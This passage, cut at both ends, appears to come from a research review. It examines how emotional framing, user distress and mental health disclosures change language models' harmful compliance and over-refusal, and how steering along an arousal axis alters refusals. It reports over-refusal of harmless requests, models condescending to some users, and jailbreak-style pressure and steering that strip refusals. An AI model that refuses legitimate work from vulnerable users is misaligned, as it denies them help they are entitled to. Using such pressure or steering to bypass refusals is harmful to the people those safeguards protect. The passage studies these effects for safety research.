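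Kuznetsov and colleagues also tried to measure the state that each story induced. For the five models with public weights, they calculated how likely each model was to give particular answers to questionnaires on anxiety, depression, stress and resilience. Across 22 long and short versions of the texts, scores on every questionnaire had a correlation of at least 0.70 with harmful compliance (negative for resilience). They conclude that measured psychological state predicts whether an attack succeeds.

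These correlations are weaker evidence that distress drives compliance than they seem. The stressful stories had high distress scores and high compliance, while the calm texts had low scores and low compliance. That gap alone can produce a strong correlation, even if the scores don't predict compliance within either group. Among the ten versions of the stressful stories, the published figures give a correlation with compliance of about −0.1 for both the stress and the depression questionnaires. The military story had the highest stress scores of the five but the lowest compliance. Longer stories did not have a larger effect either. If compliance rose in proportion to distress, the more distressing stories should have produced more of it.

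Kuznetsov and colleagues also did not test harmless requests, so they did not measure how stress affects over-refusal. They argue that their findings matter for chatbots in healthcare and crisis support, where many users are distressed. But distressed users express their distress in their own messages and usually ask about their own situation, whereas these stories were in the system prompt and were unrelated to the request.

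### Encouragement, provocation and criticism

Early experiments on confidence measured accuracy. Li and colleagues added encouraging sentences to prompts and reported relative improvements of 8% on simple tasks and 115% on a harder set called BIG-Bench. Both figures come from choosing the best of eleven sentences after seeing the results. The 115% averages a 17% gain with prompts written by people and a 213% gain with prompts generated by another program, for which the models had scored only 2.39 before the sentences were added, on a scale where a human expert scores 100. The average sentence barely changed scores on the simple tasks, and with the human-written prompts it raised the BIG-Bench score from 10.16 to 10.61.

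*NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse, with ten sentences that suggested weakness, unfavourable comparison with others, or emotions such as regret. It reported gains of 12.89% and 46.25%, again from the best sentence. On average, the sentences lowered the score on simple tasks from 56.08 to 54.37 when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it from 59.47 to 64.15 when it had five. These results are poor evidence that models respond to the emotional meaning, because encouragement and discouragement can both help, and discouragement can help or hurt depending on whether the prompt includes examples.

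Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025. They wrote 18 short additions to a prompt in encouraging, provocative and critical tones. Each tone covered the same six subjects, such as the accuracy of the answer and the model's competence and progress. An encouraging addition might thank the model in advance for a correct answer, a provocative one challenge it to prove itself, and a critical one threaten anger at further mistakes. They tested the additions on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna, all several generations old, across 23 tasks.

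Different tones worked best for different models. On nine hard tasks, provocation helped Llama 2 most, raising its average accuracy from 23.6% to 27.0%, while encouragement helped Vicuna most, raising its average from 22.7% to 24.9%. One task, keeping track of seven objects as they were shuffled, strongly influenced GPT-3.5's averages. All three tones raised its accuracy on that task, from 20.4% to between 33.4% and 41.0%.

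| Addition to GPT-3.5's prompt | Mean accuracy, nine tasks (%) | Mean accuracy without the shuffled objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 61.1 |
| Encouraging | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Provocative | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| Critical | 58.5 | 61.3 |

Without the shuffled-objects task, encouragement still raised accuracy by about two points, but criticism made almost no difference and provocation slightly reduced accuracy. The apparent benefit of criticism for GPT-3.5 therefore came almost entirely from that task. Chen and colleagues compared their additions with the bare prompt instead of a prompt with a neutral sentence of similar length, so some of the improvement on that task may have come from the added length.

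They also asked whether tone matters most on tasks of moderate difficulty, as some theories of human learning would predict. They sorted tasks by each model's original accuracy and called those between 60% and 85% the stretch zone. Llama 2 and Vicuna gained most in this zone, but GPT-3.5 gained less from encouragement there (2.5 points) than on harder tasks (3.3 points).

GPT-3.5's self-efficacy scores varied more with the wording of the sentence added to the prompt than with the difficulty of the task. Encouragement had a fairly steady effect, but the effects of provocation and criticism depended heavily on which sentence was used. Two of the six provocations and one of the six criticisms produced especially low scores at every level of difficulty. A researcher who tested only one critical sentence could therefore misjudge the effect of criticism.

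Chen and colleagues give examples that come closer to refusal, in which GPT-3.5 analysed a difficult problem after being criticised but gave no final answer. They compare this to a person avoiding a task for fear of making a mistake. If this happened often, criticism could cause something like over-refusal. But they do not report how often it happened, and none of their tasks involved a harmful request.

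### Repeated rejection

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) put nine models under more pressure than a single discouraging sentence would, by repeatedly telling them that their answers were wrong. Some conversations used puzzles, such as reaching a target number with a few permitted operations. Many of the puzzles had no solution. Other conversations used easy factual questions or ordinary requests from real users. Some rejections were neutral, while others were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

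The researchers collected 4,000 responses from each model and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate each one from 0, for no negative emotion, to 10, for a complete breakdown. Only explicit expressions of frustration or distress counted, so a model could not get a high score just by making many attempts. A second model rescored 260 responses and came within one point of the original rating for 78% of them.

Google's Gemma 3 27B was by far the most affected. In eight-turn conversations, its average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and more than 70% of these conversations scored at least 5. At worst, its responses became incoherent strings of apologies and capital letters. Responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 models were harshly self-critical but stayed coherent. Models from other developers reached a score of 5 less than 1% of the time.

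The rise in frustration required negative feedback. To check whether working longer on an impossible puzzle was enough to cause it, Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue" and kept everything else the same. The average score on impossible puzzles then stayed at about 1.7 from start to finish.

Gemma's own earlier replies made its apparent despair worse. When Soligo and colleagues hid those replies but kept the rejections, the average score rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. When they pasted the whole conversation, including the replies, into a single message, the average reached 5.7. So unlike the dogs' learned helplessness, Gemma's apparent despair depended largely on text that was still in its context.

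The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to explain why Gemma expresses more distress than other models. Soligo and colleagues compared versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo from before and after this training, giving each one the opening of a response and having it write the rest. The three families expressed similar amounts of distress before the training, which then reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. Starting from a neutral opening, the finished Gemma model expressed high frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for the earlier version and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo models.

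Reassuring text in the prompt that told Gemma to stay calm cut its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. Soligo and colleagues then paired 280 frustrated responses to number puzzles with calm responses to the same puzzles, and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the calm ones. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those with no puzzles. Scores on mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall. Ordinary training on 650 calm responses alone did not work.

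The retraining is better at preventing a spiral of distress than at stopping one that has already started. When Soligo and colleagues made the retrained model continue a response that was already very distressed, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5. They also worried that the training might only have taught Gemma to hide its distress. Measurements of the model's internals suggested that the emotional signal had weakened too, but they warn that a more capable model might learn to suppress the expression of distress while its cause remained.

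These scores measure tone, and a model can sound desperate without changing what it refuses. Soligo and colleagues did not test harmful requests. They mention a few cases in which repeated rejection led to a refusal. In one, Gemini Flash said it would stop attempting the user's task and would not reply to further messages calling it wrong. The task was harmless, so if rejection often had this effect, the result would be over-refusal. Nothing in their results suggests that a demoralised model is more likely to help with something dangerous.

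### Praise and disappointment attached to harmful requests

In May 2026, the AI security company Mindgard published a report on inducing self-doubt in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, Wang, Zou and Wu published a more systematic test, *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, which measured refusals of 296 harmful requests with and without a short addition. Depending on the request, the addition praised the model, appealed to trust, said that the user depended on the model, or expressed disappointment in other assistants. Every addition also told the model to answer directly.

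The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model trained to flatter people would give in more easily. They took three Qwen3.5 models that had not yet been through the developer's assistant training and trained each on 1,000 sycophantic responses mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. This lowered the refusal rate on pressured requests by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 points in the middle one and 27.7 points in the largest. These figures show the effect of sycophancy training on refusals under pressure, not the effect of pressure itself.

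Comparing requests with and without pressure requires other figures in the paper. The changes that Wang and colleagues report imply that, after sycophancy training, the largest model refused about 80% of the plain requests and 64% of the pressured ones. This gap of about 16 points is much larger than the effect of the stressful stories, but it applies to a model that had just been trained to please its users. Before that training, the model refused about 92% of the pressured requests.

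The gap also can't be attributed to emotion alone, because the additions included an explicit demand for compliance. A plain instruction to answer directly, with no praise or disappointment, might have worked as well. Each request came with only one of the four additions, so a difference between praise and disappointment could reflect differences in the requests paired with each. Testing every request with each of the four additions, and with the plain instruction alone, would separate these possibilities.

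Wang and colleagues undid much of the damage by adding a vector associated with sycophancy to the model's activations during training, then removing it afterwards. The idea is that the vector already produces the flattery, so the model learns less of it from training. In the largest model, this restored about 95% of the refusals under pressure that sycophancy training had removed. In the middle model it restored more than half, and the smallest refused more pressured requests than it had before sycophancy training.

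Refusals of plain harmful requests did not improve in the same way. With a milder version of the method, the largest model's refusal rate rose by only 1.7 points, while the smallest model became much less sycophantic but its refusal rate fell by 7.1 points. Sycophancy therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how a model will respond to a harmful request without flattery.

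## Do models refuse more when a user is distressed or says they are vulnerable?

Adding an anxious opening sentence to harmless requests raised refusal rates in two open models, by about 4 percentage points in one and by as much as 17 in the other. Telling a model that the user has a mental health condition had a smaller effect, averaging about two points across eight models. A bland biography that didn't mention health had a slightly larger effect than mentioning the condition. So although stressful stories made models comply with a few more harmful requests, people who mention their own distress or illness seem more likely to have harmless requests refused.

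### An anxious sentence before the request

In October 2026, Miao and colleagues tested 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests. Before each request, they placed either a calm statement or a distressed one with a similar structure. In one pair, the writer's stomach is either at ease or knotted with anxiety. The 48 pairs covered six styles, some of which named an emotion while others described a tense body or muddled thoughts. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed statements 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale.

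Half of the requests went into developing a correction for over-refusal. The results below come from the other half, which contained 128 harmless requests.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, calm → distressed | Harmful requests complied with, calm → distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.19% → 21.35% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.25% → 22.91% | 1.56% → 0.52% |

Llama's increase was only about five requests, while Qwen's was about 21. Distress had no consistent effect on refusals of harmful requests, but both models already refused almost all of them, so distress could hardly have made the models safer.

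Kuznetsov and colleagues tested the same two models with stressful stories and found that harmful compliance rose by two to three points in each. Both errors can therefore increase in the same model, as in the invented Model C, though no single framing has been shown to cause both. These statements were only a sentence or two long and came from the user, unlike the stories.

Most of the harmless requests came from test sets built to catch over-refusal, so they resemble dangerous requests. Llama refused about one in six of them even after a calm opening. Mentioning anxiety may well have no effect on whether a model answers an ordinary request, such as one for a soup recipe.

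The calm statements are also an unusual baseline. People rarely announce that they are calm before asking a question, and doing so might make a model less likely to refuse. Every version had an opening statement, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from distress and how much from calm.

Miao and colleagues defined distress as an unpleasant, highly activated feeling, which in practice meant anxiety. None of the published examples describes a user who has given up, feels worthless or doubts that they can do the task. The closest is a user who struggles to sort their thoughts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about helplessness or low self-efficacy, which could have a different effect.

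### Comfort in place of an answer

In one harmless request, the user asked how to construct a compelling fictional narrative that might resemble a deception. Llama suggested techniques such as misdirection and a consistent tone when the user said their thoughts were calm. When the user instead said their thoughts were racing and they felt deeply distressed, Llama refused and suggested that they contact a mental health professional or someone they trusted.

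Miao and colleagues labelled each model's responses to 128 harmless requests with distressed openings to count how many comforted the user without helping. They sorted the responses into direct answers, answers that also acknowledged the user's feelings, acknowledgements without an answer, and refusals. Llama left 30 of the requests unanswered and Qwen left 18.

These numbers don't match the refusal rates in the table. The published percentages give equal weight to three test sets of different sizes. Converted back into request counts, they give 25 refusals for Llama and 27 for Qwen. Llama's refusal rate therefore leaves out at least five responses that failed to help. If both counts cover the same requests, as they appear to, at least nine of the 27 Qwen responses counted as refusals contained an answer.

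Qwen's increase may therefore be much smaller than 17 points. It left 18 requests unanswered, or 14% of the total, which is about 8 points above its refusal rate after calm openings. This comparison is rough because Miao and colleagues report hand labels only for the distressed versions.

Expressing sympathy didn't usually stop the models from answering. Qwen answered 110 of the distressed requests, and 61 of those answers also acknowledged the user's feelings. Llama answered 98, and 30 of those answers did the same. Sympathetic openings may explain why some of Qwen's answers were wrongly scored as refusals.

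### Measuring the shift inside the models

To find out whether distress changed the models internally, Miao and colleagues first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activations at each layer whether a model was about to refuse. They used only requests with calm openings, and took the activations from just before the first word of the response. The best probes, at layer 22 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen, were almost perfect. Each probe's weights also give a refusal direction, which is the direction activations move as refusal becomes more likely.

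Distressed openings moved activations for harmless requests along this direction, towards refusal. They also affected the first word of the response. Miao and colleagues chose one set of words that tend to begin refusals and an equally large set that tend to begin answers. Their score, *M*, is the natural logarithm of the total probability of the first set divided by that of the second:

*M* = ln(*P*(refusal words) / *P*(answer words))

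Distress raised *M* by an average of 0.73 in Llama and 3.23 in Qwen, so the ratio typically doubled in Llama (e^0.73 ≈ 2.1) and grew about 25-fold in Qwen (e^3.23 ≈ 25). This is good evidence that the opening statement affected both models before they wrote anything. However, a sympathetic answer can start with the same word as a refusal, so some of Qwen's increase may reflect a more sympathetic tone rather than more refusal.

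### Steering the models back

The correction, EmoRSS, is meant to undo this shift. Miao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many simpler features. Of its 16,384 features, they kept the 32 whose directions aligned most closely with the refusal direction. They measured how much distress changed these features on average and converted the result into a vector, **v**. If **x** is the activation just before the response begins, the corrected activation is **x** − ρ**v**, where ρ sets the strength of the correction.

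Removing the estimated shift at its natural size (ρ = 1) reduced over-refusal from 21.35% to 18.75% in Llama and from 22.91% to 17.97% in Qwen, without increasing harmful compliance. But in Llama, a random vector of the same length reduced over-refusal to 19.53%, so the targeted vector prevented only about one more over-refusal per 128 requests.

Miao and colleagues then raised ρ to 20 for Llama and 10 for Qwen, and over-refusal fell to 7.29% in both. They note that the 32 features account for only 30.2% of the shift along the refusal direction in Llama and 59.0% in Qwen. But a ρ of about 3.3 for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen would be enough to make up for that, and they describe the stronger settings as amplified steering rather than exact cancellation. Llama's final rate is well below its 17.19% with calm openings, so the steering must also have removed refusals that distress did not cause.

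The hand labels show a real but smaller benefit. Llama answered 15 of the 30 requests it had previously left unanswered, and Qwen answered 9 of 18. Only one request across the two models changed from answered to unanswered.

Steering had worse side effects on Qwen than on Llama. Qwen's harmful compliance rose from 0.52% to 2.08%, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. Llama still complied with none of the harmful requests, and its MMLU score rose slightly. Steering also made both models less warm, turning nine of Llama's 30 sympathetic answers and 18 of Qwen's 61 into direct ones, which some distressed users might not welcome.

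Simpler remedies were less reliable. A prompt meant to reduce over-refusal lowered Llama's rate to 15.10% but raised Qwen's to 41.15%. Erasing a single refusal direction, the method of Arditi and colleagues, halved Qwen's rate but raised Llama's to 26.05%.

### Disclosing a mental health condition

A user can also state a vulnerability without sounding upset. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, March 2026) tested a single sentence in which the user says they have a mental health condition. The experiment used 176 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

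Each of eight models received every task with each of three user profiles. The first had no information about the user. The second had a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels. The third added the sentence about mental health to that biography. Comparing the first two profiles shows the effect of having any biography, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the disclosure.

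GPT-4o scored how much of each task the agent completed, and an automated judge recorded a refusal if the agent refused at any point. The table gives refusal rates with no biography, with the biography alone, and with the biography and the disclosure, in that order. Some rates are calculated from the differences Yildirim reports.

| Model | Harmless tasks refused (%) | Harmful tasks refused (%) |
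|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8 → 38.1 → 46.0 | 94.3 → 94.9 → 95.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3 → 27.8 → 32.4 | 88.6 → 90.3 → 92.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4 → 13.1 → 15.9 | 86.9 → 87.5 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4 → 15.3 → 15.9 | 48.9 → 52.8 → 59.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.1 → 1.1 → 0.6 | 44.3 → 50.0 → 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.1 → 1.7 → 2.3 | 61.9 → 65.3 → 62.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 → 0.0 → 1.1 | 35.2 → 38.1 → 43.2 |
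| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 → 0.0 | 47.7 → 56.8 → 61.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had by far the highest rate of over-refusal. It refused 49 harmless tasks (27.8%) with no biography, 67 with the biography, and 81 (46.0%) when the biography also included the mental health disclosure. The biography added 18 refusals (10.2 percentage points) and the disclosure added 14 (8.0 points), so attributing the whole rise to the disclosure would more than double its apparent effect.

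The 14 additional refusals are a net figure. Yildirim's statistical test compares the same tasks with and without the disclosure, and its result implies that Opus refused 21 tasks only with the disclosure and 7 only without it. Agents don't always behave the same way twice, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

On its own, the result for Opus would be statistically significant (*p* = 0.013), but testing eight models makes a false positive more likely. Yildirim adjusted for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. The adjusted *p*-value was 0.100, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. After the adjustment, the disclosure alone did not significantly change any model's refusals of harmless tasks, while the biography alone significantly changed refusals in Opus and Haiku.

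Averaged over the eight models, the disclosure raised refusals by 2.1 points on harmless tasks and 1.9 points on harmful ones. The biography raised them by 3.1 and 3.5 points. On these averages, neither addition made the models better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. They just refused somewhat more of both. (The Claude models had little room to refuse more harmful tasks, which makes the second pair of averages smaller than it might have been.)

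GPT-5.2's average score on harmless tasks fell from 62.3% with no biography to 51.9% with the disclosure, although its refusal rate rose by only 4.5 points. A user who makes the disclosure could get worse work from an agent without being refused.

The sentence gives the model very little information. It includes no diagnosis or expression of distress, and it is unrelated to the task. A user who asked an agent for help with a letter and explained that depression made it hard to deal with their bank would give the model far more.

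### Jailbreaks and physical conditions

Yildirim also repeated the harmful tasks with a standard jailbreak, a fixed text that tells the model to comply and forbids common refusal phrases. DeepSeek 3.2 then refused none of them, whichever profile it received. Gemini 3 Flash refused 26.7% of tasks with no biography, 33.0% with the biography and 40.9% with the disclosure. The three Claude models also refused more with each addition, reaching between 95.5% and 100%.

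In the other three models, adding the disclosure to the biography lowered refusals of jailbroken tasks, by 9.1 points in GPT-5 mini, 8.0 in GPT-5.2 and 5.7 in Gemini 3 Pro. None of these changes was significant after adjustment, but they are a reason not to treat a user's vulnerability as a safeguard. Refusals and harm can also rise together. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate on jailbroken tasks was 14.2 points higher with the biography than with no profile, but its average score for completing them was also 5.2 points higher.

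Yildirim ran a smaller test on DeepSeek 3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see whether mental health differed from other conditions. The user disclosed a chronic health condition or a physical disability instead. Neither disclosure significantly changed refusals compared with the biography alone. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless tasks after each disclosure, by 6.2 and 4.0 points respectively.

Yildirim's results give only limited evidence that disclosing a mental health condition lowers scores on harmless tasks more than disclosing a physical condition does. Compared with the biography alone, the mental health sentence significantly lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Sonnet, by 3.6 and 5.0 points, while the physical conditions did not significantly lower any model's score. But that contrast depends partly on how many models Yildirim counted in the statistical adjustment, and the same two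 drops were not significant in the main analysis of eight models. When Yildirim compared the disclosures directly with each other, the only significant difference in scores on harmless tasks was between mental health and chronic illness in DeepSeek.

This smaller test also left out Opus and Haiku, the models whose refusals of harmless tasks rose most. A physical condition might have affected Opus as much as a mental one.

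### Users with less education or less fluent English

An earlier study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), found that a model could treat a user worse because of their background, even if the user mentioned no illness or distress. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now several generations old, on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The researchers placed a short biography before each question and counted a refusal whenever the model chose none of the answers.

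| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus refused | GPT-4 refused | Llama 3 8B refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| From the US, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| From the US, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused noticeably more, and only when the biography described the user as both foreign and less educated. Most biographies had little effect on Claude's refusals, unlike the biography that raised refusals in Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A biography's effect appears to depend on the model, the task and the details given about the user.

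Some refusals were hard to justify. When a user described as a villager from Russia asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude declined to discuss it and suggested talking about the user's interests instead. It answered the question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

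The biographies were caricatures, which the researchers acknowledge may have exaggerated the results. The Russian villager, for instance, writes in broken English about fishing and old cars. In several of the published examples, Claude seems to have treated the biography as a character to play. When asked about investing, it replied as a villager who knew nothing about complicated money matters. That reply is useless and insulting, but Claude may have misread the prompt rather than decided that this user shouldn't have the information.

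In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on three classification tasks, using 15 descriptions of people by gender, race, religion or disability. The choice of model had the largest effect on false refusals, followed by the task, the description and the wording of the prompt. They concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of such descriptions.

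Refusals fell sharply in newer versions of some models. Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, compared with 0.10% for Llama 3.2 3B. The refusal rate for Google's Gemma rose from 0.19% in the first 7B model to 13.18% in Gemma 2 9B. So what Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in Claude 3 Opus may or may not persist in current models.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues described the person asking the question, while Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models how, for example, a Muslim person would classify a text. A model might refuse the second kind of request to avoid stereotyping, even if it would treat a Muslim user like any other user.

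### Insecure wording and flattery

In a small experiment in April 2026, Patel, Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave less positive feedback when the user sounded insecure. The experiment measured sycophancy, such as reassuring a user too much, and not refusal. They asked the model for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems, with and without an emotional addition to the prompt. The model then picked the more positive of its two responses. A score of 0.5 means the addition made no difference, and a higher score means more positive feedback, which they treated as more sycophantic.

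With insecure additions written by people, the scores were 0.37 for arguments, 0.37 for maths and 0.43 for poems. With insecure additions written by the model, the scores were between 0.22 and 0.27. With encouraging additions written by the model, they were between 0.61 and 0.73. Insecurity had almost no effect on accuracy in a separate test of factual knowledge.

GPT-4o mini may have given less positive feedback because it avoids flattering people who lack confidence. A simpler possible explanation is that the additions put pressure on the model. The insecure example that the researchers print expresses doubt that the model can solve the problem, and reveals nothing about how the user feels about their own work. If the other additions were similar, the result would tell us little about vulnerable users.

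The study also used one model to write most of the additions, respond to them and judge the responses. It did not test for statistical significance or measure refusals. Its conclusion calls the effects of negative emotions on sycophancy minuscule, which is hard to reconcile with scores as low as 0.22.

### Caution, stigma or keywords

The most sympathetic explanation for the extra refusals is misplaced caution around people in crisis. In both examples that Miao and colleagues print, the model recommends mental health support when it refuses, so it was clearly responding to the distress. One user asked Qwen for a story whose main character uses heroin, and some caution with an anxious user is understandable there. Caution makes much less sense when the request is for advice on writing a deceptive plot.

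In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) show how training could produce this kind of caution. They trained models to refuse supportively and refer people to outside help. The models did so almost every time they should have, but their responses became less relevant, and the training carried over poorly to other kinds of requests. Barmina and colleagues suggest more varied training examples so that models learn to respond this way selectively.

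Stigma is another possible explanation. People often associate mental illness with danger, and earlier research found that language models can reproduce such attitudes. A model that does so might treat a user as a greater risk after they disclose a mental illness. Yildirim raises this possibility but doesn't claim that it explains the results. Stigma also doesn't explain the anxiety experiment well, because those users mentioned a feeling, not an illness. The mocking replies from Claude 3 Opus look more like prejudice, but they concerned education and nationality rather than mental illness.

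Models can make assumptions about a person's emotional life based on their education. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) had five models fill in a questionnaire on abortion stigma for 627 invented women. All five attributed more isolation to women with less formal education. The experiment did not test whether such assumptions lead to refusals.

The third explanation is that certain words make a refusal more likely, whatever they say about the user. Zhang and colleagues found that adding one unrelated word associated with harm could raise refusals by 10 points or more. "Anxiety" or "mental health" might work similarly. Among the descriptions Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested, "Black" and "White" led to the most refusals on the two sensitive tasks, averaging 14.67% and 12.34%. Sensitivity to any mention of race would explain why "White" ranked second, but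 extra protection for vulnerable groups wouldn't.

For commercial models, keywords could also trigger refusals through a separate filter that works regardless of context. A filter is unlikely to explain the anxiety results, because Miao and colleagues ran open models directly and saw the shift in the models' activations.

None of these explanations accounts for the effect of a bland biography, which was larger on average than the disclosure's. Yildirim suggests that extra text may compete with the task for the model's attention. Jordan found that a harmless factual question lowered compliance in all nine models tested, which is consistent with this. Miao and colleagues used calm statements as a baseline, which should have removed most of this effect from their results.

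Testing prompts in which someone other than the user has the condition would help separate these explanations. For example, a nurse could tell an agent that a patient has a mental health condition and then ask for help with an unrelated spreadsheet. If keywords trigger the refusals, they should rise about as much as when the nurse discloses their own condition. Refusals should rise much less if the cause is caution about the user or suspicion of them.

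A model might refuse more often after a user discloses a vulnerability because it is cautious about the user's safety, or because it has absorbed the stereotype that such users are dangerous. To distinguish the two, a researcher could compare requests that might endanger the user, such as questions about long fasts, with requests that might endanger someone else, such as questions about picking locks. Caution would mostly increase refusals of the first kind, while the stereotype would mostly increase refusals of the second.

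## What links emotion and refusal inside a model?

Researchers can make a model refuse more or less often by changing its emotion-related activations. In one experiment, steering a model towards high arousal cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. This result may still be compatible with the finding that models refuse more harmless requests from anxious users, because anxious text may not move activations in the same direction as the steering did. A sentence or two of text also has a much weaker effect than that steering.

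### Finding two axes of emotion

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for valence and arousal inside three open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They started with a collection of 211,225 texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and kept only texts with a single label. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the end of the texts for each emotion and subtracted the average for neutral texts:

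**v**ₑ = (mean activation for emotion *e*) − (mean activation for neutral text)

This gave them 27 vectors, one per emotion. They also asked the model to rate the name of each emotion for valence and arousal, from −1 to +1. Llama rated fear −0.70 for valence and 0.80 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 for valence and −0.60 for arousal.

The next step was to find a direction that matched the ratings. Each vector contains thousands of numbers, so Sun and colleagues first used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the vectors differ most. They described each emotion by its position along these directions, and then used ridge regression to find the weights, **β**, that best predict the ratings from the positions:

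choose **β** to minimise ‖**Zβ** − **y**‖² + λ‖**β**‖²

Each row of **Z** holds one emotion's positions, and **y** holds the ratings, measured from their average. The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, because 27 emotions are few enough for a regression to fit noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a toy case with two directions weighted 0.5 and −0.2, an emotion at position (2, 1) would have a predicted arousal of 0.8 above average. The weights also combine the directions into a single axis. Sun and colleagues fitted one axis for valence and one for arousal, and made the two perpendicular.

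The axes matched Llama's own ratings closely, with correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. In a harder test against human ratings of 44,728 English words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounts for about 5% of the variation in how activating people find words. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack.

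Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, had similar difficulty with arousal in two other open models. They recovered valence well, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. For arousal, the correlation reached 0.45 with stories written by one model but never exceeded 0.21 with stories written by the other. An "arousal" axis may therefore depend heavily on the texts used to find it.

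### Steering along the arousal axis

This uncertainty matters because arousal had the clearest effect on refusals. Sun and colleagues steered Llama by adding the arousal axis to its activations at every layer, with strengths from −0.45 to +0.45. At +0.45, refusals on HarmBench fell from 87% to 5%. At −0.45, refusals of harmless requests rose from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest. Steering in nine random directions changed refusal rates by no more than two or three percentage points. Valence also affected refusals, but less consistently.

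The extreme figures are hard to interpret because 29% to 71% of responses were garbled at the strongest arousal settings, and a garbled response to a harmful request is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance. Weaker steering shows the effect more clearly. The table shows results for Llama on HarmBench and the probability that its response would begin with a word typical of refusals.

| Arousal steering | Refusals (%) | Probability of a refusal word first (%) |
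|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5 | 96.8 |
| −0.10 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| None | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| +0.10 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| +0.30 | 59.5 | 65.4 |

At strengths up to 0.20 in either direction, fewer than 2% of responses were broken. A strength of 0.10 changed the refusal rate by about four points in each direction. Qwen3-14B provides the clearest evidence that a larger effect is possible without breaking the model. Its refusals fell from 89.5% to 67.0% at a strength of +3.0, with fewer than 1% of responses broken.

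Steering Llama towards high arousal made it more sycophantic as well as more likely to answer. On a set of political questions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 84% at +0.30 and 61% at −0.30.

Whether the axis represents arousal in the ordinary sense is less clear. Sun and colleagues had a separate model rate Llama's responses to 130 unemotional prompts for arousal, on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering up the arousal axis raised the arousal rating by 0.50, but steering towards positive valence raised it by 0.49. Steering down the arousal axis lowered it by only 0.16, even though it greatly increased refusals.

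### Refusal words and compliance words

Sun and colleagues propose lexical mediation to explain why an axis derived from emotions would affect refusals. Refusals and helpful responses tend to begin with different words, and those words have different emotional associations inside the model. Steering towards high arousal would then make "Here" a little more likely and "I can't" a little less likely, and the rest of the response would continue from that opening.

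Llama's refusals and helpful responses tend to open with different words. "I" began 83.4% of its refusals but only 4.6% of its helpful responses, while "Here" began 19.1% of helpful responses. The table shows that arousal steering changed the probability of a refusal word by about as much as it changed the refusal rate.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether Llama needs these words to refuse. A model scores every possible next word and normally updates the scores as it writes. The researchers recorded the scores of 21 characteristic words just before the response began and kept those scores fixed. Refusals on HarmBench fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Fixing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

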